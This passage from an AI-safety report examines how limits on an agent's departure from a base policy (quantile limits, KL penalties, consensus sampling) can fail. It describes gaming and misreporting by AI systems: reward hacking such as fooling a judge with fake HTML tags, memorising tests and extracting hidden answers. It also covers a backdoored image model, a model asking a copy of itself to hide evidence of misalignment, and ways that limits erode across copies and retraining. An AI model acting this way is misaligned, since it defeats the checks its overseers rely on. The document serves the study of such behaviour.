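| Take bids | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Ask for a discount | 30% | 49% | 39.5% | 30% |
| Promise false future orders | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Ask a person | n/a | n/a | n/a | 20% |

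A quantile limit of 0.1 permits fraud in 5% of orders when the base policy is the ordinary predictor, and in none when it is the pessimistic imitator.

The imitator ranks hypotheses by weight and keeps one as plausible enough if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If the true description of the people starts with weight w, the probability that it is always among those kept is at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%.

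As long as the true description is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the people, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The same holds for a cap on the probability ratio. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

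The drawback is that somebody has to answer the questions. The 2021 paper proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have a finite expected total. So requests must become rarer, but they needn't stop. For example, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t on order t would meet this condition. By the ten-thousandth order it would ask 1% of the time, but it would have asked about 200 times in all.

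In a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients, an imitator with about half a million hypotheses learned to choose restaurants the way an employee did. No client left in any of the 20 runs, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations.

The paper also bounds the probability that the imitator, acting without an optimizer, causes an event that would be very unlikely if the person had acted throughout. The bound is so loose that, with the travel agency's settings and equal starting weights, it is useful only if the person's probability of causing the event has more than ten quadrillion zeros after the decimal point. The simulation's results were much better than the bound guarantees.

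A harder problem is that the true description of the people has to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. Someone must also choose α without knowing w. If α is too large, the guarantee fails, and if it is too small, the imitator considers many more hypotheses and asks for help more often. In a very unfamiliar situation, the plausible hypotheses may differ so much that no policy fits within the KL budget, and the agent must then refuse to act or wait for a person. The method also gives up some of the benefit of superhuman planning, since it discourages anything people might not do.

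Above all, the full version requires far too much computation to run. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the possibilities that matter.

### Sampling where several models agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes consensus sampling, a practical method based on a similar idea. Like the pessimistic imitator, it gives an answer a low probability if some of the models do, but it doesn't approximate that imitator.

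A company that uses this sampler needs several models and an estimate, s, of how many are safe, but it doesn't have to know which ones. In each round, the sampler draws an answer from one model at random and looks up the probability that each model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

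Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of a harmful answer from consensus sampling is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Suppose a company has three purchasing models that commit fraud in 0.1%, 0.3% and 90% of orders. With s = 2 and R = 4, consensus sampling commits fraud in at most 0.8% of orders. If the company then uses the sampler as its base policy with a quantile limit of 0.1, the resulting policy commits fraud in at most 8% of orders.

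Consensus sampling was tested on image models, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Sampling from a model chosen at random would return one of these pictures a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none over 30 prompts, although with so few prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. The harmful model was easy to catch because it gave zero probability to every picture except its own.

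*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that consensus sampling becomes much less secure when an adversary controls the unsafe models. It proposes tracking how often the sampler accepts answers and using this record to exclude models that seem unsafe for the task. Kalai and colleagues' bound already allows for hostile models, so the loss of security presumably doesn't exceed that bound.

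Either way, enough of the models have to be safe independently of one another. Models trained on similar text may share the same deceptive characters, and Kalai and colleagues warn that prompts designed to defeat safety training often work on many models. The models also have to assign similar probabilities to the same answers. Three models could easily do so when choosing among five ways to buy chairs, but each would word a long contract differently, so the sampler would almost always abstain.

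## Add up the limit over long tasks, many runs and successive base policies

Even if the company trusts its base policy, a limit on each token or order doesn't limit the total departure from that policy. Small departures add up over a long task, across many copies of an agent, and when developers keep replacing the base policy with the model they have just trained.

### A hundredth of a nat per token

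The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergence at each token, given the text so far. A limit of 0.01 nats a token therefore allows 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and 10,000 nats over a million. After about 1,400 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words, the limit allows the 13.8 nats an agent needs to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

If the limit applies only to the average token, the agent can use the whole task's allowance on a single decision. A limit at every token prevents that, but small increases in risk can still add up over a long task. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a break-in at each token. A limit of 0.01 nats per token lets the agent raise that chance to about 0.16%. If it does so at each of 1,000 tokens, it has a 79% chance of starting at least one break-in, compared with 0.1% for the base policy.

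Ratio caps multiply, so a cap of 1.01 on each token lets a particular 1,000-token text become about 21,000 times as likely as under the base policy.

Under a penalty, unlike a limit, the ceiling on divergence depends on how much reward the model can gain. In the usual arrangement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, training subtracts a penalty for KL divergence at every token and adds the reward at the end, so the penalty applies to the total divergence. As with a single order, that total can't exceed the largest possible gain in reward divided by β. If a finished task gets at most one point however long it takes, a longer task doesn't raise this ceiling. But the purchasing agent saves money on every order, so it can gain more reward over a year than over a day, which raises the ceiling.

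The KL penalty also tends to be larger for changes in wording than for changes in decisions. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the passages a reasoning model writes from its choices about whether to stop. The penalty for changing how the model writes grows with the length of the passage, while the penalty for changing a choice stays roughly constant. A purchasing agent might therefore incur a larger penalty for rewording a long contract than for switching from rejecting it to signing it.

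### Tasks are getting longer

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the earlier confidence intervals. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 hours METR reported before correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026. Horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days).

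If the number of tokens per task grows at the same rate, the total that a per-token limit allows grows about sevenfold a year. To hold the total constant, the company would have to divide its per-token limit by about seven every year, with a confidence interval of five to eleven.

That is a rough guide at best, because METR measures human time and a better model may need fewer tokens for the same job. METR's figures also lack horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. According to Metavert, a review found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Agents may therefore have both the largest total allowance and the most opportunity for reward hacking on the longest tasks.

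Token budgets are a more direct measure. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each cyberattack attempt, which comes to a million nats at 0.01 nats a token.

### One choice or two

Taylor used two simple games to show that quantilizers have the same problem. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base policy picks each number uniformly at random.

With a quantile limit of 12.5% on each game separately, the agent always picks two numbers above 0.875. The base policy does this once in 64 attempts. If all the hidden cost comes from such pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base policy's.

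The agent could instead rank pairs of numbers by their total and choose from the top 12.5% of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. This group includes all the harmful pairs, but the agent picks each of them only eight times as often as the base policy does, so its expected harm is eight times as high. It earns 1.67 on average, compared with 1.875 for the agent that treats the games separately and 1 for the base policy.

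The gap widens quickly with more choices. Suppose the company places 250 chair orders a year and doesn't want any kind of hidden cost to exceed ten times what the human buyers would cause over the year. The table shows how much the company can save under that limit.

| How the company applies the limit | Average savings per order | Largest multiple of the buyers' hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the human buyers | $980 | 1 |
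| q = 0.1 on every order | $2,800 | 10²⁵⁰ |
| Split a cap of ten evenly over the year (q = 0.991 on every order) | $989 | 10 |
| Choose from the best tenth of whole years | about $1,090 | 10 |

In the third row, the agent excludes only the worst 0.9% of the buyers' choices on each order, so it barely improves on the buyers. Choosing among whole years of purchasing does better, but the company would have to simulate many such years and know in advance how suppliers would respond. Either way, a guarantee that covers every possible hidden cost over a year leaves little room for improvement.

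### When costs add up and when they come from combinations

The company can do much better if it knows that hidden costs add up, meaning that each fraud and each broken chair costs the same whatever happens in other orders. The bound on each order then also applies to the total. With q = 0.1 on every order, the expected hidden cost is at most about $1.06 million a year, ten times the buyers' $106,000. This multiple stays at ten however many orders the company places.

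This fails when the harm comes from a combination of orders. Suppose the human buyers choose a certain supplier 20% of the time, and the company gets into trouble only if 20 orders in a row go there, because the supplier can then dictate prices. The buyers would do this by chance about once in 95 trillion runs of 20 orders. An agent with a ratio cap of five on each order may choose that supplier 100% of the time, and so place all 20 orders there in every run.

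Taylor gave a more extreme example. An AI system decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google, and the base policy does each half the time. Another computer records each sale as a one and each purchase as a zero, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the system chooses its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI, each decision is only twice as likely as under the base policy, but the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely. The system would be at most twice as harmful as the base policy if the harms of separate decisions simply added up, but here the harm depends on the whole sequence.

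Taylor pointed out that a quantilizer that considered each minute separately would have no reason to write such a program. The example shows only that the assumption is dangerous, because a system that did write the program would count as safe under it. Taylor thought quantilizing each choice separately is usually safe, and left open whether a weaker assumption about costs could permit it while ruling out the hidden program.

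For the purchasing agent, the more likely combinations are mundane, such as splitting a large purchase into small orders that each avoid a manager's approval, or gradually moving all the company's business to one seller. If the company can list the combinations that worry it, it can limit them directly, but it then loses some of the advantage of not having to list harms.

### Limiting how often an agent reaches each state

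Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to Markov decision processes. In this standard model, the world is in one of a finite number of states, each with a reward, and the agent's action sets the probabilities of the next state.

Every state also has an unknown penalty. The designers know only that penalties are never negative and that their average under the base policy is at most one. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. Kosoy proved that this is the policy that maximizes

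average reward − η × (largest ratio, over all states, of the time it spends in a state to the time the base policy spends there)

where η is the weight the designers put on the penalty, and later times count for less in both averages.

Kosoy's ratio therefore concerns how often the agent reaches each state, rather than how likely it is to take each action. Suppose the human buyers choose one supplier for 20% of orders, and are in the state "the last three orders all went to this supplier" 0.8% of the time. If the agent may take each action up to five times as often as the buyers do, it can choose that supplier every time and stay in that state permanently. Applying the same factor of five to the state limits the agent to being there 4% of the time. In the insulin simulation from Laidlaw and colleagues, limiting the situations reached also worked where limiting each dose didn't.

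The best policy can depend only on the agent's current state, not on how the agent reached it, provided the weight on later times shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Unlike in ordinary planning, the policy may have to be random. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that an algorithm can find it exactly in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so by this standard limiting the agent is not fundamentally harder than letting it maximize.

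However, the result holds only if the agent can observe the state, the designers know how actions lead to new states, and the harm is a sum of penalties for the states visited. If a harm comes from several things in combination, the state has to include all of them. In the share-trading example, the state would have to contain the whole file, so there would be more than 2^1,000,000 states, and even an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states would be too slow. Kosoy named unknown environments and partly hidden states as topics for later work.

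### Many copies at once

A company can also run many copies of an agent at once. Suppose the base policy breaks into a supplier's system in one order out of a million, and each copy has a quantile limit of 0.01. Each copy could then break in on up to one order in 10,000. If 10,000 copies place one order each, the chance of at least one break-in is up to 63%, compared with about 1% if all of them followed the base policy.

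The quantile limit still keeps the expected number of break-ins to at most 100 times the base policy's for the same number of orders. But human buyers could place only so many orders, which used to limit the total number of break-ins. A KL limit does worse, because a limit of 0.1 nats per copy lets each copy break in 1.2% of the time. With 100 copies, the chance of at least one break-in reaches about 70%.

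These figures assume that the copies act independently. If they don't, checking them one at a time can miss the problem. Suppose 20 copies each choose the supplier from the earlier example 20% of the time, exactly as the human buyers do, but all use the same random seed and so always make the same choice. Each copy's KL divergence from the buyers is zero, yet all 20 orders go to that supplier in one round out of five, instead of one in 95 trillion. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the joint behaviour of the 20 copies with that of 20 independent buyers.

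### Replacing the base policy after each round

Developers often train a model in rounds and set each round's limit relative to the model from the previous round. Ratio caps then multiply. If each round can make an action at most 100 times as likely, two rounds can make it 10,000 times as likely as it was under the first base policy. A fraud that had a one-in-a-million chance under that first policy can reach 1% after two rounds and become certain after three.

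KL limits don't combine this way, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose each round allows a KL divergence of one nat from the previous round's policy. The first round can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 9.5%, the second to 68%, and the third to 100%. The final policy is then 13.8 nats from the first base policy, though the three limits sum to only three. Three rounds can also make a one-in-a-trillion event certain, which puts the final policy 27.6 nats from the first. Even after two rounds, the divergence from the first base policy has no fixed ceiling, because it depends on how rare the event was at the start.

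With a KL penalty, resetting the base policy has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the best policy after i rounds is the same as the best policy after one round with a penalty of β/i. This is because each round multiplies an action's probability by another factor of exp(reward/β). The next table applies this to the chair example, with β at $1,000 per nat in every round.

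| Round | Distance from the latest base policy | Distance from the human buyers | Orders involving fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 nats | 1.0 nats | 27% |
| 2 | 0.8 nats | 3.7 nats | 86% |
| 3 | 0.1 nats | 4.5 nats | 98% |

By the third round, the agent stays close to its base policy because the base policy already commits fraud in most orders. An auditor who looked only at the second column would mistake this for better behavior.

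The remedy is to keep a copy of the first trusted policy and measure every later model against it. This is straightforward if all the models descend from that copy, but harder if the company switches to another developer's model, because two models can differ by many nats over a long contract just from preferring different wording.

### What developers use the penalty for

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is an influential example. It starts from GRPO, a common method that draws several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO normally includes a KL penalty. *DAPO* removes it on the grounds that it is unnecessary, since a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway.

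*DAPO* addresses reward hacking through the reward. It checks final answers against known solutions to mathematics problems rather than using a learned reward model, which would be easy to exploit. It scored 50 points on a mathematics competition, compared with 30 for basic GRPO. The published breakdown attributes that gain to other changes, so we can't tell whether removing the KL penalty helped.

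The recipe keeps one relative limit, called clipping. For each token, training stops rewarding the model for raising the probability beyond 1.28 times what it was when the model wrote the current batch of answers. Each new batch moves the comparison to a newer model, so at that rate a one-in-a-million token could become certain after 56 batches. Clipping only removes the incentive to exceed the limit, so a token's probability can still rise past it. *DAPO* presents clipping as a way to keep training stable.

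*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, also removes the penalty, as *DAPO* does, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trains its models with no penalty and no reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that once β is zero, the training objective no longer refers to the base model. Training still starts from that model, but nothing in the objective keeps the trained model close to it. The concern is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had.

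Researchers who keep the KL penalty for reasoning tasks often do so for stability. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) measures KL divergence from the model that produced the latest batch of answers. Without this penalty, its GRPO runs collapsed when rewards were rare, and their errors increased during training. Penalizing divergence from such a recent model can steady each update, but it doesn't limit how far the model moves over the whole run.

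A stronger KL penalty measured from the original model can limit accuracy. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty's coefficient in GRPO from 0.001 to 0.04 while training a small model on mathematics. This delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy than their own method, which varies the wording of the prompts and has no KL penalty. They attribute the lower accuracy to the model staying too close to its base. A safety limit is meant to keep the model close to its base, so a developer who cares mainly about benchmark scores has a reason to remove it.

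*Q♯* (2025) still takes the older view that the penalty protects against a flawed reward. It calls the penalty critical and credits it with reducing both reward hacking and forgetting. Ackermann and colleagues tested how much difference the penalty makes by training small Qwen models on school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checked the answer, and the other was a score from a language model judge. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which started at 37.5%.

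| Reward | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Removing the penalty did no harm with the fixed rule, but with the judge, models without a penalty learned to fool it with excess brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy collapsed. The purchasing agent's reward falls between these cases, since the amount saved is easy to check but doesn't show whether the agent made a false promise. *DAPO*'s reason for dropping the penalty therefore doesn't apply to the purchasing agent.

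A third group of recipes, including *Scaling Up RL*, keeps the KL penalty but resets the base policy. The best known is ProRL, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025. According to Ackermann and colleagues, ProRL resets the base policy when the reward stops rising, to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that training with a fixed base policy can stall even when the base policy often gives the best answer. Getting close to the highest reward requires a weak penalty, and training may then pass through a stage in which the best answers become extremely unlikely. A strong penalty with regular resets of the base policy avoids this. The model moves only a short way in each round but eventually reaches the policy with the highest reward. If the reward favours fraud, the same procedure will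 eventually reach a policy that commits fraud. These guarantees cover simplified models.

In practice, resets can still give better results than a fixed penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize posts and judged the summaries with a "gold" reward model. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed penalty and 78.1% of the time with resets. Lowering β didn't produce the same improvement, even though in theory it has the same best policy as resets, so the path training takes must matter too. The researchers think long training between resets leads to policies on which the reward model is more accurate. On a second task, following general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty for one model size and worse for two others.

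The developers of large open models also disagree. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Much less is known about closed models. *DAPO* says that OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 left out key details of their training. We can't infer from the open recipes whether the developers of today's closed models use a KL penalty, how strong it is, or how often they reset the policy from which they measure it. Without knowing how often they reset that policy, an outsider couldn't work out even from a published KL figure how far the model has moved from the first base policy.

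## Test whether stronger policies do more harm under the same limit

The arithmetic shows that an unchanged limit can permit more harm when the base policy improves, but not how often this happens with real models. To find out, researchers would have to hold the limit fixed and change the base policy. Earlier experiments did only part of this. Carey varied q but used one set of demonstrations per task, Cohen and colleagues varied the KL budget with a single base model, and AISI compared several models without a relative limit.

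### One reward, one limit and several base policies

Suppose the company has four possible base policies, from a weak model to a strong one. It gives each one the same 1,000 purchasing requests in a simulated market and draws 600 orders per request. A program ranks the orders by money saved. An auditor who doesn't know which model wrote each order, and who has no influence on the score, estimates the hidden cost of each order.

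At q = 0.01, a quantilizer picks at random among the best six orders for each request, so the company can simulate it without training anything. The same draws give results for other values of q, including q = 1, which is the base policy. To test a KL budget, the company can reweight the draws by exp(money saved/β), choosing β for each model so that the KL divergence is the same across models. This works only for budgets well below 6.4 nats (the logarithm of 600), where all the weight would be on one order.

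The table gives three invented results, in expected hidden cost per order.

| Possible result | No selection, weakest to strongest model | q = 0.01, weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy does more harm | $1 to $10 | $50 to $500 |
| Harmful orders score higher | $1 to $1 | $5 to $90 |
| Base policy does less harm | $1 to $0.50 | $50 to $10 |

The first two rows would support the claim that stronger policies do more harm under the same limit, and the last would count against it. In the middle row, the guarantee is $100 an order for both models, but the strong model does more actual harm. This could happen if the weak model's frauds usually fail to win the rebate but still anger the supplier. Those frauds would save no money, so selection would discard them, while the strong model's frauds would succeed and rank near the top. Someone who audited only the base policies would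 miss this difference.

Auditing the selected orders also gives a much tighter bound for the same number of checks. As with the buyers' past orders, a clean audit of 1,000 still allows a fraud rate of up to 0.3%. If the auditor checks one selected order for each request, 0.3% is the bound under the limit. If the auditor checks unselected orders, the company has to multiply 0.3% by 100, which gives a bound of 30%. But the tighter bound holds only for that proxy reward and that simulated market.

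The requests have to include some harms that the weakest model can't yet manage, such as break-ins. If we tested only harms that every model can already do, such as making a false promise, extra skill would add little, and we would learn nothing about break-ins.

A stronger model may also hide its harms better. Suppose the auditor catches 90% of the weak model's frauds but only 30% of the strong model's. If detected fraud falls from 9% of orders with the weak model to 6% with the strong one, actual fraud has doubled, from 10% to 20%. The company can check for this by planting frauds, including some that the strong model wrote on request, and counting how many the auditor finds.

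### Equal training is not an equal limit

Most experiments train every model for the same number of steps or with the same KL penalty, but neither holds every model to the same limit. In the chair example, the agent's KL divergence from the base policy rose from one nat to 4.4 when the best action became more profitable, even though the penalty was unchanged.

Comparing policies after the same number of training steps can mislead in the other direction. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a policy with 6 billion parameters moved less far from its starting point than one with 1.2 billion did in the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a small difference in training time can make a large difference in KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says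 that bigger policies have more room to increase reward while staying at a small KL distance.

A larger model could therefore look safer after the same amount of training only because it had moved less from its base policy. Experimenters can correct for this by measuring harm at many points during training, plotting it against each model's KL divergence from its own base policy, and comparing the models at the same divergence.

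### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each different from the true reward. They mostly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000. In some simulations they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the accuracy of their observations.

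As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was the average speed of the cars. Small agents merged their cars onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the average commute got longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

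In Riverraid, by contrast, a proxy that rewarded survival and discouraged shooting did no damage. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although a few found a bug that froze the plane where it was safe.

Some of the drops in true reward are not obviously harmful. In the insulin simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. True reward fell because Pan and colleagues defined it so that lower expected cost meant higher reward. At their prices ($1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin), avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units.

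None of these agents had to stay close to a base policy, so the study is evidence about how more capability affects an unrestricted optimizer, which is the problem relative limits are meant to solve. The sudden falls are still a warning for anyone running the test. If a harm appears only above some threshold of capability, results from three weaker models can look reassuring even though a fourth, stronger model would cause it.

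Pan and colleagues also tried to detect problematic policies by measuring how far their actions were from those of a trusted policy. In one traffic task, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence, was higher for a problematic policy than for an acceptable one 89% of the time. In the COVID task it was higher only 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another measure, based on how much the distance varied during a run, reached 88% on COVID but only 57% on a different traffic task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but no single measure of distance reliably identified the problematic ones.

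### Two model sizes at the same KL divergence

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, includes a brief experiment that comes closest to the test we want. They compared two GPT-3 models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both trained on the same human demonstrations. One small reward model supplied the proxy reward for both, and the gold reward model measured true quality. They used best-of-n, where an equal n gives an almost equal KL divergence, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

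The gold scores of the larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The researchers had thought the larger policy might start to overoptimize much sooner. It gained less from optimization, but it started with better answers. A second comparison, with a much larger proxy reward model, gave similar results.

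For ordinary answer quality, this result is evidence against the claim. A developer who replaced the smaller model with the larger one and kept the same KL budget would have lost about as much quality to flaws in the proxy, and would have started with better answers.

It is weaker evidence about fraud or break-ins. The researchers compared only two model sizes, and they suggest that the larger model may only have predicted the human demonstrations more accurately. In the purchasing example, this would be like comparing a rough imitation of the buyers with a better one, when the worry is about a model that can do things no buyer could. An average quality score is also a poor measure of rare, serious harms. The researchers warn that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their results may not hold for models that are.

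*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) helps explain why size might make so little difference. It studies a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and proves that a budget of K nats can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K).

The same reasoning applies to a hidden cost that is normally distributed under the base policy. A KL limit of one nat would then allow the expected cost to rise by at most 1.4 standard deviations, and a limit of ten nats by at most 4.5. If two base policies had the same standard deviation of hidden cost, the same limit would allow the same maximum increase in expected harm, even if one policy were much more capable. If the stronger policy's standard deviation were ten times as large, its maximum increase would be too.

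Fraud doesn't fit this pattern. In the chair example, one nat raised the expected hidden cost by 2.6 standard deviations because nearly all of the cost comes from one rare action. Testers should therefore record the whole distribution of harms under each base policy, as well as the average.

To check their theory, Aouad and colleagues drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from one fixed model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and varied the proxy reward model and its training data. They found that the gain a proxy can support grows very slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it. Repeating the experiment with several base policies, one proxy and a separate measure of harm would come close to the test described above.

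### Larger language models in recent experiments

The studies below, from 2025 and 2026, compare models of different sizes, but none holds q or the KL divergence fixed across the models.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the model answered or refused, and favoured refusal. The others added points for words that matched a reference answer, then for mentioning things in the image. The same much larger model judged the answers from all four sizes. The table gives the share of answers it classed as reward hacking, which includes needless refusals and generic replies.

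| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or refuse | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus matching words | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus things in the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but with the simplest reward, training still made 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse. Every run used the same KL penalty coefficient, 0.04, so models of different sizes may have moved different distances from their base policies. Refusing a harmless question also takes no skill, so a larger model has no advantage at it.

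The trend also depended on the training method. In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a high reward for one exact refusal phrase. With DAPO, hacking fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With RLOO, a method that compares each answer with the average of the others, hacking stayed at 67% to 68%. The share of harmless questions on which RLOO made the answers worse rose from 79.5% to 86.1%.

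Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) got mixed results in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where they trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. During training, a 4-billion-parameter judge chose the better of two stories, and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge measured quality. When the training judge gave only a verdict, larger policies wrote better stories.

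When the training judge reasoned before its verdict, the largest policy reached the highest quality but also declined earliest. Its quality peaked at about step 130, compared with about step 320 for the policy with 4 billion parameters, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of roughly 460 steps. This is what we would expect if stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But the policies shared a penalty coefficient, not a KL budget, so the largest may have declined earlier because it moved further from its base policy. Raychev and colleagues don't trust their KL records enough for a precise comparison. There was also only one training run per setting, so the difference could be due to chance.

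Their separate judge also missed repetition across stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy opened with the same line. A judge's quality ratings are therefore not necessarily a good measure of harm.

Other studies don't show a steady trend either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models without a KL constraint. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models didn't immediately collapse at similar KL divergences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, as did models with smaller KL budgets. Model size may therefore affect the kind of hacking even if it doesn't affect the amount.

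Some experiments can't isolate the effect of a stronger policy because they change other things at the same time. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the proxy reward model is always the same size as the policy, and the larger policies also have a different gold reward model. If a larger policy did better, we couldn't tell whether the policy, the proxy or the gold reward model was responsible.

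### Stronger agents and harder tasks

Studies of coding agents mostly find less hacking by stronger models, though they don't apply a relative limit. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped less on the hidden tests.

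Zhao and colleagues count this whole drop as reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But an agent that honestly tries to make two features work together but fails gets the same result, so part of the improvement with capability may just be better programming.

The drop also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Similarly, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that five frontier models mostly hacked more as tasks got harder.

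This complicates any comparison on a fixed set of tasks, because those tasks get easier as models improve. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less, but it found no significant trend over time across the models tested. It couldn't rule out that the more capable models still hack, but on harder tasks.

A company with a better purchasing agent will probably give it harder negotiations. So besides the requests that all the models share, the test should include some chosen separately for each model to be equally hard for it, such as requests that model fails about half the time.

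### When cheating changes the measure of capability

Reward hacking persists in frontier models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts.

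| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and it thinks prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

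We can't learn from this result what a relative limit does, because outsiders don't know which base policy OpenAI would measure from or how far training moved the model. The model might cheat because its base policy already did, because training rewarded cheating, or because a limit was too loose. Comparing it with an older OpenAI model wouldn't show which explanation is right, since the reward and the training data have probably changed as well.

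METR also warns that if visible misbehaviour declines in future, the reason may be that models have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. The possibility of concealment is a reason to plant known harms in the test, as the company could do with its auditor.

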